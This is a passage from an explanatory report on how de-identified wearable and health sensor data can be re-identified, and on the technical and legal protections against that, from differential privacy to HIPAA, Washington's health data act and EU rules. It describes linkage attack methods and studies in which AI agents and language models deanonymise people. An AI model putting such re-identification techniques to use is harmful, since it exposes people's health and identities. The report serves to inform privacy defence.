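Activity data still helped the model match adults. It matched about 280 using activity alone, compared with about one expected from guessing. Adding activity to demographics cut the share it failed to match from 19% to 5%.

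The test also favoured the attacker. Both halves of each person's activity came from the same sensor in the same week, while an employer and a clinic might hold data from different devices and different years. The demographic facts came from a single interview, so they matched exactly in both files. An employer might not know a worker's household income, or might have an outdated record of their education. Na and colleagues also tested files in which a quarter of the people in each were missing from the other. The model was still right for 90.5% of adults, counting cases where it correctly found no match, but the researchers expected accuracy to fall substantially with less overlap.

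A simpler attack on real ring data found far fewer matches. In *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues used data from a study of about 600 University of Vermont students who wore Oura rings and answered weekly surveys. They tried to link a file of ring data to a file of survey answers by week, stress score and hours of sleep, and found four matching records. Students' reports of their sleep often differ from what a ring measures, which probably made matching harder.

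### Why a short list flatters the attacker

*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies that identified people from wearable data. The studies typically identified 86% to 100% of people correctly, and some needed only a few seconds of recording. But all except four had fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers always had a complete list of them. A model in such a study might only have to decide which of 30 known people had produced a recording. Someone who found the same recording online would have to search a whole population, in which many more people resemble one another, and might not know whether their list included the right person.

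Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, measured how much the size of the group affects identification. They used three minutes of walking data per person, recorded by wrist sensors in later rounds of the same US survey. In one test, the model learned from some of those seconds and tried to identify people from the rest. In a harder test, it learned from one day's walking and tried to identify people on a later day. The table shows how often its first guess was right.

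| People to choose from | Seconds mixed at random | Tested on a later day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 2% |
| Everyone (13,367 or 10,770) | 10% | 0.03% |

Better tuning raised the figures in the last row to 41% and 5.2%. Koffman and colleagues emphasise that their best model placed the right person in the top 1% of its guesses 96% of the time. That result comes from the easier test, and the top 1% of a group of 13,367 is about 134 people. Such a shortlist would still help an attacker who also knew the person's age and sex.

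*Sharing digital health data responsibly*, an article on research data, calls identification from routine movements "not a speculative risk, but a current reality". Koffman and colleagues' results support this much more for small groups than for large ones. An employer with 100 staff has a short, complete list of people the data could belong to, which makes identification easy, so these small studies are more relevant to the risk from employers than to the risk from strangers.

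The other difficulty is that the right person may not be on the list. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this using electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that some watches can also make. Its model compares a recording with those of known people and labels it "unknown" if no match reaches a set level of confidence.

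They report 85% accuracy on data from 109 people, close to the 86% they report for an attacker who has the whole target dataset. They report 74% for a more realistic attacker, who doesn't know which people are in the dataset. Most of the recordings came from datasets of heart patients, whose heartbeats may be easier to tell apart.

At the researchers' preferred setting, the model wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to a known person and failed to recognise 12.8% of known people. Suppose an attacker has named ECGs for 100 people, all of whom are in a public dataset of 10,000. At those rates, the model would recognise about 87 of the 100, but it would also give a known person's name to about 1,544 of the 9,900 strangers. At most about one in 19 of its matches would be right. The attacker could accept only higher-confidence matches, but would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

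Even a correct match doesn't always reveal a name. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for finding a pattern unique to one person without learning who that person is, and it puts research on fitness trackers, ECGs and glucose monitors in this category. To find the name, an attacker needs a recording already linked to that person's name for comparison. A stranger is unlikely to have one, but a device maker, clinic, insurer or employer might.

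### Rebuilding a person's trips

Location data are easier to connect to a person because most people sleep at one address. Some organisations that publish trip data therefore delete the user number as well as the name, so that nobody can tell which trips were made by the same person. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (Ströbl and Kapp, 2025) tested whether an attacker could still link those trips.

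Their program linked two trips if the second began soon after the first ended, and in the same place. It treated places where trips began in the morning or ended in the evening as likely homes, and grouped trips by home. It then merged groups that shared rarely visited places. The researchers assumed that an attacker knew four places the target had been, and when. They used this information to find the target's group of trips.

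The researchers scored the result from 0 to 1, deducting points for missing the target's trips or including someone else's. The median score was 0.72 for 74 people in Berlin and 0.28 for 73 people in Beijing. For the most exposed quarter of the Berlin group, the program recovered on average about 18 of a person's 21 trips and included only one wrong trip. Someone who had seen such a person four times could learn about most of that person's other trips that fortnight.

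Fitness apps often let users hide the start and end of a route. Ströbl and Kapp imitated this by cutting 100 to 300 metres from both ends of each trip. The median score fell by 0.15 in Berlin but rose slightly in Beijing, so this protection is unreliable. The groups were small, and in a full city dataset many more trips would start on the same street. But Ströbl and Kapp caution against assuming that larger datasets are safer, because a person's risk depended more on their habits than on how many trips they made.

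AI agents could reduce the work needed to match records without names to people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to identify people in the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings without names that researchers had earlier linked to public reviews. In the version with the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, while an older matching method identified 56.0%. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous online profiles to real people with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours.

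Neither study used sensor data. An agent can't match a heart recording to a name without a named recording to compare it with, but it could search for public information that matches other details in a de-identified file, such as a race result that fits a recorded run.

### Coarser data

Publishing less detailed activity data is a simple remedy, but it achieves little if exact ages and incomes remain in the file. In Na and colleagues' test, replacing 20-minute blocks with daily totals cut the match rate from 5.9% to 0.2% when activity was the only data used, but only from 95% to 87% when the file also held all six demographic facts. Na and colleagues recommend combining the data of many people with different demographics, so that no row describes one person.

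The US research programme All of Us replaced participants' locations with broader regions and randomised collection dates for 329,084 people, according to *A decade of research on genetic privacy*. The article describes the risk of re-identification in well-maintained genetic databases as "not significant" at present, but also "non-trivial".

Coarser data are less useful for medicine. Monthly averages can show that someone walks less than last year, but not that their heartbeat was irregular at 3 a.m. When researchers need that detail, the data's owner can keep it in a secure enclave, where approved researchers can run analyses but can't take the data out. Hallaj and colleagues say this may be the most secure way to share research data, but that it costs more and makes combining studies harder.

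### Keeping data on the device, or unreadable off it

With on-device processing, a phone or watch analyzes the raw readings itself and doesn't upload them. A watch could warn its wearer about an irregular heartbeat without sending any heart data to the maker. A break-in at the maker's servers would then expose none of that data, and police who wanted it would have to obtain the device.

Keeping health data on the device protects people only if the result stays there too. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI in psychology, notes that inferred mental states are often more sensitive than the behavioural data behind them. An app that kept a month of movement data on the phone but uploaded "probably depressed" would still expose the more sensitive information.

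Many people also want to back up their data or see it on a second device. End-to-end encryption allows both without letting the company read the copy. But the company then can't analyse the data on its servers, and a user who loses every device and recovery key may lose the data too.

Encryption also stops protecting data once the wearer shares it with a linked app. Tracking code inside an app may be able to copy what the user types before the app encrypts it.

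### Training a model without collecting the data

Developers often want data from many people to train a model. Federated learning lets them do this without gathering the raw records in one place:

1. A server sends the current model to each participant, which may be a phone, a hospital or a country.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changed model.
3. The server averages the changed models, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and starts again.

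Suppose a model contains a single number. A phone with 100 records returns 0.4 and a phone with 300 records returns 0.6. The server's new value is (100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.6) ÷ 400, or 0.55.

In *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026) used federated learning to estimate students' moods from phone data in six countries. Their model reached an AUC of 0.744 and did better than models trained on pooled data. But the comparison was uneven, because the federated model could use extra sensor features from each country, while the pooled models used only features common to all six. Kalpande and colleagues cite an earlier federated study of mood whose accuracy was about 10% to 15% below that of pooled training.

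Each participant in the system was a whole country, so each country's data, from between 17 and 52 students, was still stored in one place. This setup could help a research group that can't send data abroad, but it doesn't keep students' records on their own phones.

*From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* warns of attacks that reconstruct training data from the model updates participants send. Finished models can leak information too. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) found that common ways of training foundation models on heart recordings can reveal whether a particular person's data were used. If everyone in the training data had heart failure, learning that someone was included would reveal their diagnosis. Sana (2026), in *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection*,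 points out that encrypting data in storage and transit doesn't prevent this kind of leak.

### Differential privacy, with numbers

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. Organisations usually meet it by adding random noise. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S:

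Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection. At an epsilon of 1, changing one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. At 5 the limit is 148 times, and at 10 it is about 22,000 times. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection. Unlike the protection from removing names, this limit holds whatever other datasets an attacker has.

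Suppose a company wants to publish the mean daily steps of 1,000 people. It first caps each person's count at 20,000 to limit how much one extreme walker can affect the mean. Changing one person's count from 0 to 20,000 then moves the mean by 20,000 ÷ 1,000, or 20 steps, which is the most any one person can change it. The standard method adds noise to the mean from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose scale is this maximum change divided by epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, the scale is 20. The noise then shifts the published mean by 20 steps on average, and by less than 60 steps 95% of the time, which hardly matters if the true mean is 8,000.

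Now suppose the company publishes the mean every day for a year. Each new figure reveals a little more about the same people. Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the epsilons add up. To keep the yearly total at 1, each day's epsilon can be only 1/365, so the noise needs a scale of 20 × 365, or 7,300 steps. The company could add less noise if it published less often.

| What the company publishes in a year | Figures | Noise scale for each, in steps |
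|---|---|---|
| One yearly average | 1 | 20 |
| Monthly averages | 12 | 240 |
| Weekly averages | 52 | 1,040 |
| Daily averages | 365 | 7,300 |

With daily noise that large, the company might publish a mean of 1,000 steps one day and 15,000 the next, when the true mean was 8,000 on both days. A larger group solves much of the problem, since with 100,000 people the scale of the daily noise would be only 73 steps.

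Tighter accounting also reduces the noise needed. Basic composition adds up the worst-case privacy loss from every release, but the total loss usually grows more slowly than that. If the company uses Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and accepts a one-in-100,000 chance that the privacy loss exceeds the limit, the noise needed grows with the square root of the number of releases. The standard formula then gives a standard deviation of about 1,850 steps a day, compared with about 10,300 for the Laplace noise. That is still too much for 1,000 people, but for 100,000 it would be under 20 steps.

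### The cost in accuracy

Ghasemizade and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on the Vermont students' data. They used differential privacy to create artificial records that resemble the real ones, then checked whether the artificial records led to the same findings. A model trained on the real survey data explained 71% of the variation in stress scores. Models trained on artificial data explained 68% at an epsilon of 5, but only 39% at an epsilon of 1, which gives stronger privacy.

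A finding about sleep held up less well. In the real ring data, students' stress scores were about 0.9 points lower for each hour they slept above their own average. The difference shrank to 0.3 points at an epsilon of 5 and reversed at 1, with more sleep linked to slightly more stress. The researchers recommend an epsilon of 5 as a compromise. In a test at an epsilon of 10, an attacker trying to tell whether eight chosen records were in the original data did little better than guessing. But the test covered only those eight records and one type of attack, and the formal guarantee at 10 is weak.

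*Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* reports that in a 2025 test on predicting high blood pressure, a smaller epsilon also made the model less accurate, especially for people without the condition. This could mean more false alarms.

Sana tested fall detection, where a missed fall can leave an injured person on the floor. On one dataset, the F1 score fell from 0.933 without noise to 0.837 with the noise added by ordinary private training. Sana's own method, which adds less noise when a batch of training data contains more falls, reached 0.870 but still missed about one fall in seven.

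Even that result came with an epsilon of about 35, which formally allows the inclusion of one record to make a result more than a quadrillion times as likely. The true protection is probably even weaker, because Sana calculated epsilon from the largest amount of noise the method uses, and the method often uses less. The guarantee also covers only one short stretch of movement, and each of the 38 people in the dataset supplied many. A company could advertise such a model as "differentially private", so the claim means little without the epsilon and a statement of whether the guarantee covers a whole person or only one record.

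### When a named person hands over the data

All these safeguards are designed for people who want to keep their data from anyone who might misuse it. But in an insurer's reward scheme or an employer's wellness programme, the customer or worker sends the data under their own name. An insurer cannot do without the name, because it needs to know whose premium to change, and the wearer unlocks any encrypted data for it. Federated learning could even help the insurer by producing a better model to apply to its customers' data.

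Differential privacy doesn't help here either, because it adds noise to hide one person among many, and this data describes only one person. If daily step counts are capped at 20,000, protecting one person's count at an epsilon of 1 would need noise with a scale of 20,000 steps. An insurer couldn't set a price from the result, so it would have no reason to accept it.

Processing data on the device could reduce what people hand over. A phone could add up a year of activity and send the insurer only the owner's status, such as Gold, without any sleep or resting heart rate data. The insurer could then infer much less about the customer's health. But someone too ill to walk would still be reported as Bronze, and someone who refused to report anything would still lose the discount.

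## What does the law forbid, and where does it stop?

Some privacy laws apply only to certain holders of health data, so they bind a hospital but not an app company that has the same record. US federal health privacy law mainly works this way. Other laws, including those of the European Union and some US states, protect health data as a type and bind almost anyone who holds it. Consent usually satisfies both kinds of law, so they rarely stop an insurer or employer from using data that the wearer has agreed to hand over. A law that bans a particular use, such as setting a premium, could stop this, but few such laws exist.

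### One heart rate, two sets of rules

HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, binds most healthcare providers, health plans and the firms that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. If a cardiologist adds a heart rate from a patient's watch to the patient's chart, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but not the watch company's. If the patient then has the clinic send the whole chart to a health app, HIPAA generally doesn't protect the app's copy either, even though it contains the patient's diagnoses.

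If the clinic hires the watchmaker to monitor its patients, HIPAA binds the watchmaker as a contractor, but only for those patients' data. Two identical heart-rate records held by the company could therefore fall under different laws. Perez-Pozuelo and colleagues note that HIPAA-compliant services from companies such as Fitbit may protect people in some research or employer programmes, but not consumers who use the same device on their own.

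Under HIPAA, a clinic may use a patient's record for treatment, billing and running its business without asking the patient. It needs written permission to sell the record or to use it for most marketing. Patients can complain to the government about a violation, but they can't sue under HIPAA.

HIPAA also stops applying to data once a hospital has de-identified them. One approved method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and device serial numbers. The list doesn't include step counts or heart rates. Except for ages over 89, it also doesn't include the six demographic facts that identified 81% of adults in Na and colleagues' test. The hospital can't use this method if it knows of a way to identify people from the remaining data, but it might not know what data an employer has.

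### When a health app must confess

Since 2009, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule has required companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell people when someone obtains their data without authorisation. In 2024 the FTC amended the rule to make clear that it covers health apps, and that a breach includes a company's own unauthorised sharing of data as well as a break-in. The company must notify the people affected within 60 days. If 500 or more people are affected, it must notify the FTC at the same time.

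The rule applies only to products that can draw data from more than one source. It would cover a smart ring's app that can also import records from the phone's health store, but perhaps not a simple diary in which the user types in her weight.

The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against the drug-discount company GoodRx and then the ovulation tracker Premom. Its cases against Flo and BetterHelp relied instead on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. A company that clearly explains how it will use data for advertising and gets its users' agreement has no breach to report, so the rule does more to stop secret sharing than to limit secondary use.

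### Washington protects the data itself

Washington passed the first state law to protect consumer health data outside HIPAA, according to WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's stated reason in the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) was that people expect HIPAA to protect their health data, but it doesn't cover certain apps and websites. The act covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including vital signs and health information that a company infers from other data, for example with machine learning. If a phone app used location data to label someone as depressed, the label would be health data, even though the location data might not be.

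The table shows what the maker of a sleep-tracking ring would need under the act.

| What the company wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Collect data that the sleep tracker requires | A published health-data policy |
| Collect data for another purpose | Consent for that specific purpose |
| Share data when the service doesn't require it | A separate consent |
| Sell data | A signed form that names the buyer, describes the data and purpose, and expires after a year |

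The company may not refuse service to someone who won't sign the sale form. A broker reselling the data would need another signed form naming the next buyer, which makes bulk trading impractical. Customers can also demand a list of everyone who received their data. If a customer asks for deletion, the company must pass the request to those recipients, who must delete their copies too.

The act gives much less protection against employers, insurers, lenders and government. It doesn't cover people acting as employees, so a worker couldn't use it to challenge a company's use of a fatigue band at work. It excludes government agencies, and it exempts personal information already subject to federal financial-privacy or credit-reporting law, or to the state's privacy rules for insurers. A smart-ring maker would still need consent to send sleep data to a life insurer, but the act might not govern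 what the insurer did with the data.

It is not entirely clear whether the act covers a step count alone. The law firm Miller Nash writes in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) that fitness-tracker data are now "routinely treated as protected health data", but cites no court ruling under the act to support this.

### Enforcement so far

Washington's attorney general and private citizens can both enforce the act. Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) describes the first private case, which a Washington resident filed against Amazon in February 2025. She alleged that Amazon had collected biometric data and location data that could show when she sought healthcare. Amazon told News From The States that it forbids publishers to send it such data and discards any it receives by accident. A similar ban did not protect Meta in the Flo case, though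 that case was brought under a different law.

According to Usercentrics' *Washington My Health My Data Act Guide* (2026), lawsuits have focused on tracking code in apps and websites. No court appears to have ruled yet on data from a watch or ring.

People who sue under the act must do so through the state's consumer protection law and show an injury to their business or property. Leaked information about a pregnancy can be very harmful without costing anyone money. In a later case against a cannabis retailer, the plaintiffs argued that they had not received the full value of the services they paid for. Mondaq's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* says it is unclear whether the court will accept this argument. Flo's users sued under California's eavesdropping law, which does not require an injury to business or property.

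In August 2026, the Washington attorney general's office published a report that recommended filling gaps in the law with limits on secondary use of data, a ban on deceptive design and a register of data brokers. WilmerHale notes that the state still lacks a general privacy law, although other states have modelled theirs on a 2019 Washington bill.

### Other states, and two bills

Nevada has similar rules on consent and sale, but its residents can't sue under them, according to Epstein Becker Green. *States Passing New Restrictions on Health Data Sharing* reports that Connecticut requires consent before a company collects or processes consumer health data. Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026) also lists Virginia as having a consumer health information law. Twenty states have general privacy laws in effect, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

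California has used its general privacy law to penalise a company for sharing information from which illness could be inferred. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website. The state alleged that Healthline had shared readers' activity with advertisers, including visits to articles about illnesses such as Crohn's disease. Reading such an article suggests that someone is ill but doesn't prove it. Greenberg Traurig's *California CCPA Settlement Health Website Penalized for Tracking Non Compliance* (2025) calls this the first US regulatory fine for disclosing inferred sensitive information.

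The complaint also relied on purpose limitation, a rule that companies may use data only in ways people would reasonably expect. As National Law Review explains, the state argued that Healthline's readers would not expect advertisers to learn what they had read. The same argument could apply to a sleep app that sold its estimates of users' stress, but California has not tested it in such a case.

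New York may be the next state to enact a health privacy law. Inside Privacy's *New York Governor Vetoes Restrictive Health Privacy Law* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a health privacy bill in December 2025. Legislators passed a revised version in 2026, and ACLU's *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills* urges her to sign it. Nixon Peabody's *New York renews push to enact Consumer Health Information Privacy Act (NYHIPA)* (2026) says the bill would cover apps, wearables, websites and advertising, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *Take two* (2026) says it would take effect within six months of signing. There appears to be no public record of her decision as of early December.

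A bill in Congress, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA), would create HIPAA-like rules for data from wearables and health apps. It cleared a Senate committee in August 2026 and awaits a full Senate vote, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*. The committee removed a duty on health apps to tell users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (2026), by the health-data company Sahha. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

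### Europe covers inferences, even wrong ones

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. It gives extra protection to data concerning health, which an organisation may use only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, medical care or scientific research. An organisation also needs a legal basis for any new purpose incompatible with the original one. Britain kept much the same rules after leaving the EU.

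The EU's Court of Justice has read this protection broadly enough to cover many inferences:

- In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that made certain officials publish their partner's name. The name could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so publishing it counted as processing sensitive data.
- In 2023, in a case against Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct.
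- In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the customer might be buying them for someone else.

Under these rulings, if a company wrongly labels someone as depressed, that label should still count as health data. The company can't escape the rules by arguing that its model is unreliable, even if the model is wrong about most people it flags.

The status of the raw readings is less certain. A month of step counts might reveal nothing about health until someone analyses them. Perez-Pozuelo and colleagues found that, in its 2020 privacy policy, Fitbit treated the activity data it collected directly as if they were not health data, but promised to seek explicit consent for health data from other sources. The court's later rulings make that position harder to defend, but none of them concerned step counts.

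The GDPR permits some uses that a wearer might dislike. An insurer can offer a discount for activity data if the customer explicitly and freely consents. Employers cannot rely on consent as easily, because regulators doubt that staff can freely refuse. Perez-Pozuelo and colleagues also note that companies can use the research exception, subject to safeguards and national law. They add that regulators lack the resources to supervise so many devices and apps, and cite a 2019 study in which many health apps did not disclose that they processed specially protected data.

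### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, has the clearest list of forbidden secondary uses. It will also make far more health data available for research by requiring hospitals, device makers and other holders to supply data on request, including data from wellness apps. The smallest firms are exempt unless their country decides otherwise.

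Someone who wants the data must apply to a national health data access body and explain the purpose. If approved, they receive a permit for up to ten years. They analyse the data in a secure computing environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. People can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may override an opt-out for some public-health work and important research.

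The official text on EUR-Lex forbids anyone who obtains data this way to use them for the following purposes.

| Area | Forbidden use |
|---|---|
| Insurance | Excluding people from cover or changing their premiums |
| Employment | Discriminatory decisions about job offers |
| Credit | Excluding people from loans or changing loan terms |
| Advertising | Any advertising or marketing |
| Harmful products | Developing products such as tobacco, alcohol or anything designed to be addictive |

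The regulation also forbids using the data for any decision that harms a person or group and has legal, social or economic effects, which would cover dismissing existing staff. Police work isn't on the list of allowed purposes. Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations*, advise that any purpose missing from the list is forbidden, even if the regulation doesn't explicitly prohibit it. Their guidance isn't legally binding, but the regulation's wording supports it.

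The bans apply only to data obtained through this system. An insurer that gets sleep records directly from its customers doesn't need a permit, so the ban on changing premiums doesn't apply to those records. The regulation therefore doesn't affect existing reward schemes.

Trained models may create another gap. Allowed research includes training algorithms for health products, so a company could use the data to build a model that predicts illness from sleep. An insurer could later run that model on its own customers' records. It is unclear from the text whether this would be a forbidden use of the original data. Andacheh and colleagues list automated decisions and monitoring for misuse among the issues that need further work.

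None of these bans is in effect yet. The regulation begins to apply on 26 March 2027, but its rules on secondary use don't start until 26 March 2029, or 2031 for some types of data, including genetic data.

### The AI Act and its delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. It classes several uses as high-risk, including:

- selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring workers' performance
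- assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

High-risk uses remain legal, but the developer must test and document the system, manage its risks, check the quality of its training data and design it so that people can oversee it. A life insurer could meet all these requirements and still charge higher premiums to people who sleep badly.

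These duties may not cover some reward schemes, because the act's definition of AI excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. A scheme that gives fixed points for steps and fixed refunds for points is probably excluded. If an insurer replaced the points with a model that predicted each customer's risk of death, the duties would apply. The list doesn't name car insurance, where tracking is most established.

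An amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for all the uses listed above. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that EU legislators adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026 and that it would take effect on 27 July. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms the new date for credit scoring. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), slow progress on technical standards helped cause the delay.

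According to Orrick, the duties will cover a system already on the market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

The amendment could also help lenders find out whether a score unfairly penalises people with depression. The amended act allows companies to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. Orrick notes that it doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

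The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025, and the amendment didn't delay it. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their bodies or behaviour, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't, for example, use a wristband to detect which staff are angry. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions under the act, so a mining company can use a cap that detects when a driver is falling asleep.

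The European Commission's guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. Under them, neither general monitoring of stress at work nor a system for detecting burnout or depression in staff counts as a medical reason. The guidelines aren't binding. The ban covers only workplaces and education, so it wouldn't stop a gambling company from inferring a customer's mood. A separate ban on manipulative AI might apply if the company used the inference to distort the customer's choices and caused significant harm.

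### Could wearable data have a law like the one for genes?

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and bars employers with at least 15 staff from using it in hiring, firing or promotion. Genetic information includes family medical history as well as test results.

With few exceptions, GINA also forbids employers to request or buy genetic information, so workers don't have to prove that it influenced a decision. In 2015 a jury awarded $2.2 million, before a legal cap on damages, to two warehouse workers in Georgia whose employer had asked for cheek swabs to find out who had been leaving faeces in the building. The tests cleared both men and provided no information about their health, but the request itself was illegal.

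Employers may collect genetic information in a voluntary wellness programme, but federal rules forbid them to pay staff for it, which removes much of the pressure to agree. No equivalent rule stops an employer from paying staff for a year of sleep data.

GINA doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. In 2020, Florida barred those insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums. GINA also doesn't protect people once a disease has appeared.

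GINA is hard to copy for behaviour because many people can choose to walk more, whereas no one can change their genes. The studies of Vitality's Apple Watch scheme suggest that rewards encourage some people to walk more, and a ban on pricing by activity would end those rewards. This is a reasonable objection for steps, but a weaker one for sleep or resting heart rate. A night-shift worker or the parent of a newborn can't just decide to sleep better, and illness limits what many people can change.

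GINA also distinguishes the risk of a disease from the disease itself, and wearable data can blur that distinction. Slower typing might predict Parkinson's disease, or it might be an early symptom. If legislators copied GINA's wording, an insurer could claim that the slower typing was a symptom and therefore unprotected.

Genetic information is also easier to define than behavioural data. It comes from tests and family histories. Perez-Pozuelo and colleagues stress that digital phenotyping draws on extremely diverse data and can cause a wider range of harms. A law against using any behavioural data would stop car insurers from considering speeding and lenders from considering missed payments, so a workable ban would have to be narrower. It could forbid insurers and employers to infer health from sensor data, or list forbidden decisions, as the European Health Data Space does.

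Life insurers also object that if bans of this kind stop them from considering a risk that applicants know about, people at high risk may buy more cover and raise the price for everyone. This concern is less pressing for wearables at present. Life insurers rarely seem to use watch data to assess applications, so a ban would mostly preserve current practice.

One of the main arguments for GINA applies to wearables whether or not people can change their behaviour. Congress wanted people to take genetic tests and join studies without fearing for their job or health insurance. Someone who expects an insurer to see their heart data might stop wearing their watch and miss a warning of an irregular heartbeat. The case for a similar ban is therefore strongest for health inferences from passively collected data, and weakest for points that people earn by choosing to exercise.

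### One sleep record in five hands

The table shows the main rules that apply to a year of sleep data from a smart ring. The US column includes Washington's act, which has no equivalent in most states.

| Who holds the record | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | HIPAA allows use for care, billing and running the clinic; sale and most marketing need written permission | The GDPR allows use for care; from 2029 approved researchers can get access unless the patient opts out |
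| Ring maker | HIPAA usually doesn't apply; the FTC can act against deception and secret sharing; Washington requires consent for uses the service doesn't need | Use of health data usually needs explicit consent; from 2029 the maker must supply data for approved research |
| Employer | Disability law limits compulsory collection but allows voluntary programmes; Washington's act doesn't cover people acting as employees | Consent is rarely a safe basis; the emotion-recognition ban already applies; AI hiring and monitoring tools face high-risk duties from December 2027 |
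| Life insurer | State insurance law generally allows pricing by health; HIPAA and GINA don't prevent it | Discounts are possible with explicit consent; AI pricing faces high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Data broker | No general federal ban on sale, though a 2024 law bars sales to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; Washington requires a signed form for each buyer | Sale is generally illegal without explicit consent |

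## Can consent, contracts and research rules prevent secondary use?

Consent, contracts and research rules prevent some secondary use, mostly in research. Privacy law often lets a company do what the wearer has agreed to, so much depends on what people understand when they agree. People read little of what they agree to, and giving them more detailed choices has not yet been shown to help. App-store rules and research contracts forbid some uses outright, but the people whose data are collected usually can't enforce them.

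### Agreeing once to a stream of data

A patient who consents to a blood test knows roughly what the laboratory will look for, but someone who lets an app read their heart rate agrees to years of readings and to whatever anyone later learns to infer from them. A watch owner who agreed in 2018 could not have known that Apple's researchers would detect pregnancy from such data in 2025. *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping*, an article on shared research databases, adds that participants may not distinguish between agreeing to join a study and agreeing to have their data processed.

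Data is also more likely to leak the longer someone keeps it. Kilgallon (2022), in *Passive Data Use for Ethical Digital Public Health Surveillance*, points out that even a very low risk becomes high over a long enough period. If a database had a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak over 20 years would be about 18%.

One person's data can also reveal things about others. *AI-enabled passive digital phenotyping of experiential negative symptoms in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes phone sensing that records how often a patient calls or messages, how quickly they reply and when they are near other people. Such records can reveal intimate patterns even without the content of messages. A friend who answers the patient's messages at 2 a.m. becomes part of the record without being asked. A company can also apply a model trained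 on volunteers' data to people who never agreed to take part.

### What people read and understand

The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 US students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. About 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that allowed the network to share data with employers and to take the user's first-born child as payment. People might read more carefully when an app asks for medical data, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on that.

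Research participants usually get a better explanation, but many still misunderstand what they agreed to. A 2015 analysis by Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled studies of people in clinical trials and found that about three-quarters understood they could withdraw at any time, but only about half understood that their treatment was chosen at random.

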